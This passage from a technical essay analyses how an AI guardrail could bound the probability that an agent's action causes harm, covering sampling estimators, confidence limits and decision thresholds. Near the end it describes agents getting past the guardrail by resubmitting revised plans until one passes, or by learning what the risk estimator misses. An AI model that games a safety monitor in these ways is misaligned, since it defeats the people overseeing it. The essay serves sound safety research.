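Early in a story there is little toxicity to measure, so activations better predict how toxic the story will become. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single run is 1.6 times the true probability, which makes the method only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The other two groupings are less efficient than plain sampling. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of 28 percent, so its close match with the averages is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

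The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from 2024, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues show in detail, the reference probabilities were 0.026, 0.038 and 0.0025, which are too high to count as rare for a guardrail. The best version of their method averaged 0.022, 0.032 and 0.0031, closer than either of the two rival methods. One rival was the method of Angell and colleagues, and the other, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), learns how likely each unfinished text is to end in the target event. In the two more common categories, every method's average was too low, and the weighted ensemble's estimates varied at least as much as estimates from 1,024 plain samples would have.

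Weighted ensemble sampling had a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changed. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity limit after sampling, which raised the reference probability to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the same stories to estimate it. The weighted ensemble's estimates were between 2.85 and 3.30 × 10⁻⁴, while the two other methods, which had targeted the original event, gave 1.13 and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. A guardrail would face the same problem if it reused hypotheses drawn from a skewed proposal after its developers recognised a new kind of harm.

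In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues define a series of distributions over complete answers, each favouring the rare event more strongly than the last. They sample each distribution with a Markov chain that proposes changes to whole answers, then combine all the samples using an estimator from physics, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. The estimator treats the samples as draws from one large mixture and solves for each distribution's unknown normalising constant, so neighbouring distributions have to overlap. They compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random selections from the existing samples, so the intervals can't allow for a kind of answer that no chain reached.

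### Splitting hypotheses while a network builds them

A language model writes an answer token by token, and a GFlowNet builds a hypothesis step by step, so a program could also split unfinished hypotheses by copying the promising ones and letting the network complete each copy with fresh random choices. This method doesn't need a Markov chain to alter finished hypotheses, and the unbiasedness proof by Bréhier and colleagues applies to it.

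On its own, multilevel splitting would estimate how often the network produces harmful hypotheses, including all the network's errors. But the proof also covers the average of any function of the path, provided the average is finite, so the program can multiply the predicted harm of each finished hypothesis by the path weight (prior × likelihood × backward probability ÷ forward probability). This gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of prior × likelihood × harm. Dividing it by a similar estimate of the unknown total, which is the same sum without the harm, gives an estimate of the harm probability. Large path weights, such as those of the overlooked family, can still make the result unstable. Splitting helps only if the copied fragments can grow into that family.

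The score for an unfinished hypothesis would ideally be the chance that it ends up harmful, weighted by how well the finished hypothesis fits the data. A second network could learn to predict this from examples. If the examples came from the first network, they would include almost nothing from the overlooked family, so the second network would give that family's early fragments low scores. Grouping fragments by the network's activations, as Liu and colleagues do, would give these fragments a better chance of surviving, because every occupied group keeps at least one fragment. They would still have to appear in the sample and differ enough from ordinary fragments to form their own group.

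## Putting an upper limit on the harm probability

A guardrail needs evidence that the harm probability is below its threshold before it allows an action. An upper confidence limit can provide this evidence, but a point estimate cannot. The limit is computed from the draws, and at 95 percent confidence it falls below the true harm probability in at most 5 percent of runs. A lower limit, which is much easier to obtain, exceeds the true probability in at most 5 percent of runs at the same confidence level and supports a refusal.

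### Why danger is easier to show than safety

Markov's inequality states that a quantity which is never negative reaches 20 times its average at most one time in 20. The ordinary estimate is never negative, and its average is the true harm probability. With 95 percent confidence, therefore, the harm probability is at least

lower limit = 0.05 × ordinary estimate.

Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, apply this to importance sampling. The limit holds for any proposal and any number of draws. In the three-group example, a run that draws from the overlooked family once gives an estimate of 0.101 and so a lower limit of 0.00505, just above the 0.005 threshold. One draw from the family is therefore enough to justify a refusal.

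Gogate and colleagues also derive a limit from the largest single value of weight times harm. For 1,000 draws and 95 percent confidence, the program divides that value by about 19,500, which gives a limit of 0.00513 in the same run. Another version uses the smallest of several independent estimates. With five estimates, half the smallest is a lower limit with 97 percent confidence. However, at least one of the five runs would almost certainly miss the family, and the limit would then be about 0.0005.

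None of this applies to the self-normalised estimate, which is biased. It is 1 when every draw predicts certain harm, so a twentieth of it, 0.05, would be a false lower limit for any action with a smaller harm probability.

No similar rule gives an upper limit. Suppose another harmful family has half the posterior mass, taken from the ordinary hypotheses, and the proposal draws it once in a billion draws. Its weight is 500 million, and only about one run in a million includes it. In nearly all other runs, the ordinary estimate is still about 0.001, because ordinary hypotheses contribute nothing to it. Any rule that used the values of weight times harm from those runs to set an upper limit below one half would be wrong almost every time. The guardrail needs more information, such as the largest weight that any hypothesis could have.

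### What a cap on the weights buys

Suppose no weight can exceed *b*, for instance because a fixed share of the draws comes from the posterior. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a limit for values between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by *b* gives

upper limit = estimate + √(2*V* × ln(2/δ) ÷ *n*) + 7*b* × ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(*n* − 1)),

where *V* is the sample variance of weight times harm and δ is the permitted share of wrong limits. This is called an empirical Bernstein limit. The middle term allows for the variation seen in the sample. The last, the range term, allows for large values that the sample may have missed, and it depends only on the cap and the number of draws.

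With 1,000 draws, a cap of 10 and 95 percent confidence, the range term is 7 × 10 × 3.69/2,997 = 0.086. That is 17 times the guardrail's threshold of 0.005, even if the draws contain no harm. Reducing the range term to 0.005 takes about 17,000 draws.

The older Hoeffding limit ignores the sample variance and adds *b* × √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)), which is 0.39 in this case, to the estimate. The range term in Bennett's inequality is about one-ninth the size of the one in the empirical Bernstein inequality, but Bennett's inequality requires the true variance. A run that misses the overlooked family badly underestimates that variance.

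### Counting posterior draws that predict no harm

A guardrail that could draw exactly from the posterior would need no weights. If the harm probability is *p* and harmful hypotheses predict harm with certainty, the chance that *m* independent draws are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*m*. When all the draws are harmless, setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*m*. The limit also holds when hypotheses predict harm with probabilities between zero and one, because the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that predict any harm is at least *p*.

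Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Recent tests of AI systems use the same arithmetic. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 independent components and gives an exact upper limit of 0.139, but notes that this guarantees nothing about kinds of component the test did not include. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 harmless results are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the number required is inversely proportional to the rate being ruled out.

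The table shows how many draws each method needs if none of them predicts harm.

| Method | To reach 0.005 | To reach one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, cap of 10 | 6 million | 150 trillion |
| Empirical Bernstein, cap of 10 | 17,000 | 86 million |
| Best possible with a cap of 10 | 6,000 | 30 million |
| Exact posterior draws | 600 | 3 million |

Any method that uses only the cap on the weights needs at least as many draws as the third row shows. If the harm probability were 0.005 and all of it came from hypotheses with a weight of 10, each draw would have a 0.0005 probability of picking one of them. It would then take about 6,000 draws to reduce the chance of never picking one to 5 percent.

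Taking a tenth of the draws from the posterior is one way to get a cap of 10. Of 6,000 such draws, 600 come from the posterior, which is the number the zero-count rule requires by itself. The cap therefore provides no more assurance than those 600 draws would alone.

Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra draws. A 5 percent chance of a wrong limit may be too high for a guardrail that checks many actions. Lowering that chance to one in a million raises the number of exact posterior draws needed for a limit of 0.005 from about 600 to about 2,760. However, a very cautious limit cannot replace an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper limits used as conservative inputs can backfire in later decision calculations.

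### When a skewed proposal does better

A skewed proposal can give a tighter upper limit than the zero-count rule if it provably covers every harmful hypothesis well. The cap then needs to apply only to harmful hypotheses, and it can be far below 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis discuss a suitable case. Suppose harm means getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. (The far smaller figure printed in their paper is a mistake.) The proposal tosses a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. A sequence with *k* heads has weight

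0.5¹⁰⁰ ÷ (0.9^*k* × 0.1^(100 − *k*)),

which shrinks by a factor of nine with each extra head. The largest weight of any harmful sequence therefore belongs to those with exactly 90 heads, and it is 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶. With that as the cap, a typical run of 1,000 draws gives an empirical Bernstein upper limit of about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. The zero-count rule would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ draws to get as low.

Most of this gain comes from the proof. If no harmful hypothesis has a weight above *c*, then

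harm probability ≤ *c* × (probability that the proposal draws a harmful hypothesis).

For the coin this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, about four times the true value, before anyone draws a sample. Sampling only refines the figure.

A proof was possible because the weight follows a simple formula over every possible outcome. A neural network's proposal has no such formula, so low weights on all the harmful hypotheses seen so far don't prove that the rest also have low weights. If a guardrail cannot rule out something like the overlooked family, its skewed draws are useful for finding harm but cannot give a tight upper limit on the probability of harm.

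### High-confidence evaluation of untried policies

The closest developed practice is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of results from an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how well a new one would perform. It weights each recorded sequence of actions by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted a lower limit on performance so that a company would not replace a working policy with a worse one.

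The first test used a standard simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Performance lay between 0 and 1, and the weighted average over 100,000 sequences of up to 20 steps was 0.191. The largest weighted value in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. The table shows the lower limits on performance that four methods gave with 95 percent confidence.

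| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed value) | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The last method is their own. It truncates the weighted values, then applies the empirical Bernstein formula with the truncation limit as the cap. Truncation can only reduce the average, so a lower limit on the truncated average is also a lower limit on the true one. The best truncation limit was about 100. They choose this limit using a twentieth of the data and compute the confidence limit from the rest, because the proof holds only if the truncation limit does not depend on the values it truncates.

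A second test simulated visitors to a large company's website. The old policy for choosing advertisements got clicks 0.38 percent of the time and the new one 0.43 percent. Even with truncation, it took 2 million sequences to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact limits can require prohibitive amounts of data in fields such as robotics, and describes approximate bootstrap limits that need less data. These would be unsafe for a guardrail because, in a typical run of the three-group example, the bootstrap would resample only the families already found and give an upper limit of about 0.00105, a tenth of the true harm probability.

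Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit still holds if the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions, because the missing data can only reduce the estimate. Missing data and truncation also reduce an estimate of harm, which is dangerous because an upper limit based on that estimate could be too low.

### Limiting harm by measuring harmlessness

A guardrail can put an upper limit on the harm probability *p* by estimating the probability of no harm. It averages weight × (1 − harm), which has a mean of 1 − *p*, and subtracts a lower limit on this mean from 1. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this mirroring and credit its first use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues. The method needs no cap on the weights. Truncating them or missing some harmless hypotheses only raises the upper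 limit.

Mirroring works because normalised weights average one. If the draws show only 0.989 of the posterior to be harmless, the calculation treats the remaining 0.011 as harmful, whether or not the program has found the hypotheses in it. In a typical run of the three-group example, the truncated empirical Bernstein method with a truncation limit of 2 gives an upper limit of about 0.11. The guardrail would correctly not certify the action as safe, even though it had never drawn a hypothesis from the overlooked family.

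The skew toward harm makes this limit much looser. Suppose the overlooked family did not exist and its mass belonged to ordinary hypotheses, so that the true harm probability was 0.001. With half the draws harmful, the random split between harmful and harmless draws adds so much noise that getting the limit down to 0.005 would take about 470,000 draws. By comparison, 1,000 draws from the exact posterior, one of them harmful, give an exact limit of 0.0047.

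Mirroring also requires the normalised posterior. If the program estimates the unknown total of prior × likelihood from its own draws, the missing 0.010 is left out, and the harmless share appears to be 0.999. A valid limit would need an upper limit on that total, and finding one is the original difficulty.

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) study this total in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. Markov's inequality turns an unbiased estimate of the total into a lower limit. To get an upper limit, they run an annealing method backwards from an exact posterior draw, which gives an unbiased estimate of 1 divided by the total. Markov's inequality then gives a lower limit on that reciprocal, and hence an upper limit on the total.

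When data are simulated, the hypothesis that generated them is an exact draw from the posterior. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper limits on real data. Developers could therefore use their method to test a guardrail's estimate of the total on simulated problems, but not to certify the estimate on a real problem.

### Limits that hold whenever sampling stops

All the limits so far assume that the program fixes the number of draws in advance. If it instead keeps drawing until the upper limit falls below the threshold, each new limit is another opportunity for a misleading result, and the error rate can exceed 5 percent. A confidence sequence avoids this by computing a limit after each draw such that the probability that any of them is ever wrong is at most 5 percent.

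Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct such limits by imagining a gambler who bets against a claimed value. To test the claim that the harm probability is at least *v*, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In the mirrored version, each draw multiplies this wealth by

1 + stake × (weight × (1 − harm) − (1 − *v*)).

If the claim is true, the expression in the outer brackets averages zero or less, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. This holds for any stakes, provided the gambler sets each one before seeing the draw. Ville's inequality, a stronger form of Markov's, then implies that the wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the wealth reaches 20, the program can immediately reject the claim and stop.

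With exact posterior draws, all the weights are 1. If *v* is 0.005 and the gambler stakes everything on every draw, each harmless draw multiplies the wealth by 1/0.995, and the wealth reaches 20 after 598 harmless draws. This gives the same result as the zero-count rule, but the gambler loses everything if one draw predicts certain harm. If the gambler stakes half the wealth each time, reaching 20 takes 1,194 harmless draws, plus about 276 more for each harmful draw.

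The gambler could also bet directly that weight × harm will be below *v*. A single large weight could then cost more than the gambler owns, so the stake has to be small enough that the gambler can cover the loss from the largest possible weight. With weights capped at 10 and no harm found, this bet needs about 6,000 draws, the minimum for that cap.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested their confidence limits on the task of labeling images of handwritten digits. On average over five runs, 657 samples from the old policy were enough to show with 99 percent confidence that the new policy was better. A direct trial of both policies needed 440 samples, but it would have meant using the new policy before anyone knew it was better.

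Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to proposals that change during sampling, so a guardrail could adjust its sampler based on earlier draws and still have a valid limit. Their limits depend on the variation in the sample rather than on the largest possible weight. They illustrate the difference with a medical trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are about 5, although the largest is 1,000.

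*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies betting limits to claims about how the internal parts of neural networks work. It divides the weighted results by a known cap, computes the limits, and multiplies them by the cap. It notes that Hoeffding-type limits grow in proportion to the cap, which can make adaptive sampling slower than plain sampling. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares direct weighting with computing a separate limit for each group and dividing the permitted error among the groups. Neither approach is always better. Direct weighting can be much more efficient, but it does worse when a group's sampling probability is small relative to its share of the target.

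*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the cap with a weaker assumption, a known bound on the average of the weighted reward raised to some power between 1 and 2. This allows weights with infinite variance, but a guardrail could not check the bound from its own draws. In the three-group example, the average of (weight × harm)² is 1.0, while the estimate from a typical run would be 0.000002.

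### What the limits take for granted

These limits all assume that the weights, or the posterior draws, are correct. The stated confidence accounts only for random sampling error, so errors in the likelihood can make a limit wrong far more often than the stated confidence implies.

The zero-count rule is just as vulnerable to a network that underestimates the probability of a harmful family. Suppose the network gives the overlooked family a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.010, so each draw has only a 0.0011 probability of being harmful. In 52 percent of runs, 598 draws would include no harmful hypothesis, and the guardrail would report with 95 percent confidence that the harm probability was at most 0.005. With exact posterior draws, this would happen in about 0.13 percent of runs.

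## Deciding whether to act, refuse or sample more

Whether a guardrail should block an action depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the action would achieve, so even an exact harm probability isn't enough to decide.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let *G* be the gain from acting if no harm follows, and *L* the loss if harm does follow, both compared with refusing. If the harm probability is *p*, the expected value of acting is

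(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*,

which is positive when

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The threshold of 0.005 in the three-group example therefore corresponds to a harm 199 times as large as the gain. In units of *G*, the average value of acting is then 1 − 200*p*, so an action with a harm probability of 0.011 loses 1.2 on average, and one with a probability of 0.001 gains 0.8.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews the classic model, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Refusing an action is like treating, because it prevents *L* if the action is dangerous and gives up *G* if it is not. Setting *B* = *L* and *H* =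 *G* gives *G*/(*G* + *L*) again. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk in both the probability and the value of the outcome. For a guardrail, *L* must therefore be the loss if harm occurs. Reducing *L* because harm is unlikely would count the low probability twice.

The formula also assumes that refusing is safe. If refusing leads to the same harm with probability *r*, the threshold rises to (*G* + *rL*)/(*G* + *L*). In the example, an *r* of 0.002 gives a threshold of 0.007. In their 2026 account of the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent needs a cautious default action. They also distinguish the threshold for a single decision from the limit on the whole deployment's risk.

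### When only the mean matters

Suppose the action's harm probability, *p*, is 0.001 under half the posterior and 0.011 under the other half. The value of acting, 1 − 200*p*, is 0.8 in the first half and −1.2 in the second, an average of −0.2. A guardrail that used only the mean of *p*, 0.006, would get the same answer. The spread makes no difference because the value of acting is linear in *p*.

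Howard (1988) makes this argument in general form in *Uncertainty about Probability*. To be consistent, anyone who is unsure of a probability and has to decide without further information must use the mean of their distribution for it. Howard rejects the median, which some analysts had suggested.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to statistical tests in *Decision curve analysis*. A statistician who has to catch a train can take either of two buses, which arrived in time on 70 and 67 percent of recorded trips. The difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.6), but the statistician has to take one of them and should take the one with the better record. In a medical example, a model tested on 600 men would spare 9 of every 100 men a prostate biopsy. Its advantage over biopsying everyone falls just short of statistical significance, and a study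 would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of confirming it. Vickers and colleagues conclude that waiting for significance would hurt patients, and that uncertainty should affect only the decision whether to collect more data.

Howard notes an exception for repeated events, with nuclear power plants as his example. If the agent takes the action above and harm follows, the hypotheses that predicted 0.011 become more probable relative to the others, and the probability of harm from a second such action rises from 0.006 to 0.0102. If all the hypotheses had predicted 0.006, it would have stayed at 0.006. A guardrail that approves many similar actions at once therefore needs the whole distribution of predicted probabilities.

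### Why a raw estimate is not such a mean

Howard's argument is about the mean of what someone believes after considering all the evidence. A raw importance-sampling estimate is not that mean, even when it is unbiased. If *p* is 0.011, unbiased estimates from many runs average 0.011. To make a decision, the guardrail instead needs the average of *p* over all the situations in which it would get the same estimate. An estimate of 0.001 can come from an action with a harm probability of 0.001, or from one with a harm probability of 0.011 when the sampler missed the larger family of harmful hypotheses.

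In the three-group example, the estimated probability of harm is 0.001 in 90.5 percent of runs, and the guardrail allows the action. Allowing it leads to an average loss of 1.2, so the rule's average loss is about 1.09 per run, compared with zero for always refusing. The very high estimates in the remaining runs bring the average estimate back up to 0.011, but they don't prevent the losses in the runs where the guardrail wrongly allows the action.

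The statistician at the bus stop can ignore variance because errors in the two percentages are about as likely to be too high as too low. But an estimate that is usually far too low and occasionally far too high needs some correction before anyone compares it with a threshold.

### Confidence limits and margins

One correction is to compare the threshold with an upper confidence limit, but the guardrail can then be too lax or too strict, depending on the limit. In a typical run of the example, the estimate plus 1.64 reported standard errors is 0.00105, so the guardrail still allows the action. A limit that is valid for weights capped at 10 is too strict, since after 1,000 draws it blocks every action, however safe. Even with 598 exact posterior draws, a guardrail that allows an action only if no draw is harmful would block an action with a harm probability of 0.001 about 45 percent of the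 time, losing 0.8 each time. The usual 95 percent confidence level is also a convention that does not take *G* and *L* into account.

Another correction is to push the estimate upward because underestimates cost more. Suppose that underestimating *p* costs *a* times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. Raising the reported figure slightly helps if *p* is above it and hurts if *p* is below it. The two effects balance when

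*a* × (chance that *p* is higher) = chance that *p* is lower,

so the best figure to report is the one that *p* exceeds with probability 1/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 19, that is the 95th percentile. (The loss function of Parulekar and Liu builds a similar preference into the choice of estimation method.)

Refusing whenever the 95th percentile of *p* exceeds the threshold can again double count the loss, because a threshold of 0.005 already reflects a loss 199 times the gain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that *p* is 0.011, and otherwise it is 0.001. The 95th percentile is 0.011, so the guardrail refuses. But the mean is 0.002, so acting would yield an average net benefit of 0.6 times the gain.

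A margin for the estimator's tendency to underestimate doesn't have this problem. Bengio and colleagues propose setting the guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error, and developers could choose the size of the margin by testing the sampler on problems small enough to solve exactly. In the example, though, the margin would have to multiply the estimate by at least five, and it would then also block an action whose probability of harm really is 0.001. No margin can block one action and allow the other, since both produce the same estimate.

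### Allowing for a missed family

The guardrail can instead treat the estimate as one piece of evidence and state the chance that the sampler missed something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) develop this idea for scientific reports on catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

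P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

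For the guardrail, let *m* be the chance that the sampler missed a harmful family with a posterior mass of 0.01. The harm probability is 0.001 if it missed nothing and 0.011 if it missed the family, so

corrected harm probability = (1 − *m*) × 0.001 + *m* × 0.011 = 0.001 + 0.01*m*.

| Chance of a missed family, *m* | Corrected harm probability | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
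| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.475 | 0.00575 | −0.15 |

The guardrail should refuse once *m* exceeds 0.4, even though it is then still more likely than not that the sampler missed nothing.

To find *m*, the developers need the chance that such a family exists and the chance that a run would miss it. Suppose that before the run they put the chance that the family exists at 50 percent. A run of 1,000 draws would miss it 90.5 percent of the time, so if the run finds nothing, *m* is still 0.905/(0.905 + 1) = 0.475, and the guardrail refuses the action. If tests with planted families had shown that the sampler misses only 14 percent of families like this one, *m* would be 0.14/1.14 = 0.12, the corrected figure would be 0.0022, and the guardrail would allow the action.

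The correction matters more as the threshold falls. If the estimate and the threshold were both ten thousand times smaller, but a missed family could still have a mass of 0.01, a 1 in 25,000 chance of missing it would be enough for a refusal. Nobody can measure a chance that small for a neural sampler. Ord and colleagues face the same difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that critics feared might destroy the Earth. They work out what values of the unknown terms would be acceptable, instead of estimating them. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They see no basis for being that confident without a further argument.

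Their evidence that flaws are common includes the safety report for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. A key analysis in the report took about 30 steps to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning, although the risk they calculated after fixing it was even lower. Other errors have led people to underestimate the danger. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The same sort of error occurs in the example when the sampler leaves out the family that holds most of the harm.

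Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Missing a family of hypotheses when sampling is an error of calculation. A wrong likelihood is closer to an error of model, and a language that cannot express the true hypothesis is closer to an error of theory. The chance *m* is therefore too low if it covers only sampling errors.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an extremely low estimate is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that a flaw in a middling estimate could just as well have made it too high. Some chance of error will always remain, but they say a second, independent argument reduces it. Two samplers that each miss a family one time in ten would both miss it one time in a hundred, but only if their errors were independent.

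### When more draws are worth their cost

A guardrail can usually take a few more seconds to draw more hypotheses before deciding, whereas a doctor often has to decide the same day. Economists call the gain from doing so the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this as the expected net benefit with the new information minus the expected net benefit without it.

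Take *m* = 0.475, so that the guardrail would refuse if it had to decide now, for a value of zero. Suppose it can make further draws from a sampler that follows the posterior, each of which finds the overlooked family with probability 0.01. If it finds the family, it refuses. If it finds nothing after enough draws, it acts. After *n* draws the expected value is

0.525 × 0.8 − 0.475 × 1.2 × 0.99^*n* = 0.42 − 0.57 × 0.99^*n*.

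This is 0.21 for 100 draws and 0.41 for 400. If the loss from each draw is a ten-thousandth of *G*, the loss from 400 draws is 0.04*G*, and the best number of draws is about 400.

The original skewed proposal finds the family only once in 10,000 draws, so it would need that many to provide the benefit of those first 100. Making them would offset everything the action could gain. Draws from a different source are more worthwhile than more draws from a sampler that has already missed something.

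A program can easily miscalculate the value of further sampling in two ways. First, it might rely on the run's own standard error, which is usually so small that more draws would appear worthless. It has to use *m* instead. Second, it might evaluate only the next draw. No single draw can turn this refusal into a permission, because it takes 31 posterior draws without the family to bring *m* below 0.4. The program would therefore stop immediately, although 400 draws together are worth ten times their cost.

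Doctors face the same three-way choice between treating, testing and doing nothing. In the model that *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* extends, one threshold separates testing from treatment. For the guardrail, a batch of 100 posterior draws with a penalty of 0.01 is worthwhile when *m* is between about 0.013 and 0.64. If *m* is lower, the guardrail should act at once, and if *m* is higher, it should refuse unless a larger batch is worth its penalty.

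### Actions that get many tries

A guardrail that wrongly passes a dangerous action only 5 percent of the time may sound reliable. But if an agent submits twenty such actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, the guardrail would have to pass each plan no more than about 0.26 percent of the time. An agent can get past the guardrail without intending any deception if it keeps revising its plan until a version passes.

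*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. With three options of equal value, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options. The effect weakens when the options differ in true value, though less quickly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error, which raised the expected shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart.

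An agent that picks the plan with the lowest estimated harm selects for underestimates in the same way. This selection also means that developers who add up the logged estimates for allowed actions to check the risk of a whole deployment will get a figure that is too low. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that each choice can be the best one available even though the estimated total is too optimistic. If a guardrail allowed 1,000 actions like the one in the example, each with an estimate of 0.001, the estimates would add up to one expected harm, but the true expectation would be eleven.

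Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior for the true values, then choosing by the resulting means. The noisier an estimate is, the more this pulls it toward the prior. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of how this can change the choice. Nine boxes of coins have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, and a tenth has a reliable label of 50. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. Other readers object that it is often unclear which prior to use. It is also often unclear what chance *m* to use for a guardrail.

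Pooling the draws is a simpler remedy for repeated submissions. If the agent submits the action from the example twenty times and the guardrail judges each run of 1,000 draws separately, the action is almost certain to pass at least once. If the guardrail combines the runs, a single draw from the overlooked family among the 20,000 brings the estimate to 0.006, and the guardrail blocks the action. The action then passes only 13.5 percent of the time. Pooling requires the guardrail to recognise reworded versions of a plan as the same plan, which may be hard.

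Pooling runs doesn't help against an agent that has learned what the sampler misses, because every run then misses the same things. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as one of the open problems that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Refusing on the worst plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose another approach, in which the guardrail searches for a plausible hypothesis that predicts serious harm and blocks the action if the predicted harm exceeds the threshold. They give two versions of this rule, neither of which uses the average.

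In the simpler version, the guardrail finds the hypothesis with the highest posterior × predicted harm. On the lawn these products are 0.003 for rain, 0.008 for the sprinkler and 0.030 for the burst pipe, so the guardrail uses the pipe's prediction of 0.60 and stops the lorry. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. Any hypothesis with a higher product must then predict more harm than the true one, so its prediction is a safe upper limit. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the hypotheses all differ in what they predict, and that the true one is on the list with a prior above zero. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

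The other version drops the assumption of independent observations. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which is the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it kept. In the lawn example, the sprinkler ranks first, rain has 0.15/0.95 = 0.16 of the running total, and the pipe has 0.05. With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps the sprinkler and rain, and the harm estimate is 0.02. With α at 0.04, it also keeps the pipe, and the estimate rises to 0.60.

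If α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's harm estimate is never below the true harm probability, however long the guardrail runs. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which is also used to prove the betting limits on harm. One divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis does not rise on average as data come in, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ.

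Nobody knows the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and it may be tiny. If the prior halves for each extra bit, a theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then have to consider almost every hypothesis that fits the data at all.

The rule has an advantage when the record of harm might be unreliable. Suppose harm means actual damage under one hypothesis and damage recorded by a sensor under another. As long as the sensor works, the data cannot favour either. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both, so it can block an action that would disable the sensor even if that action is harmful under only one of them.

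### What the rule does to the sampling problem

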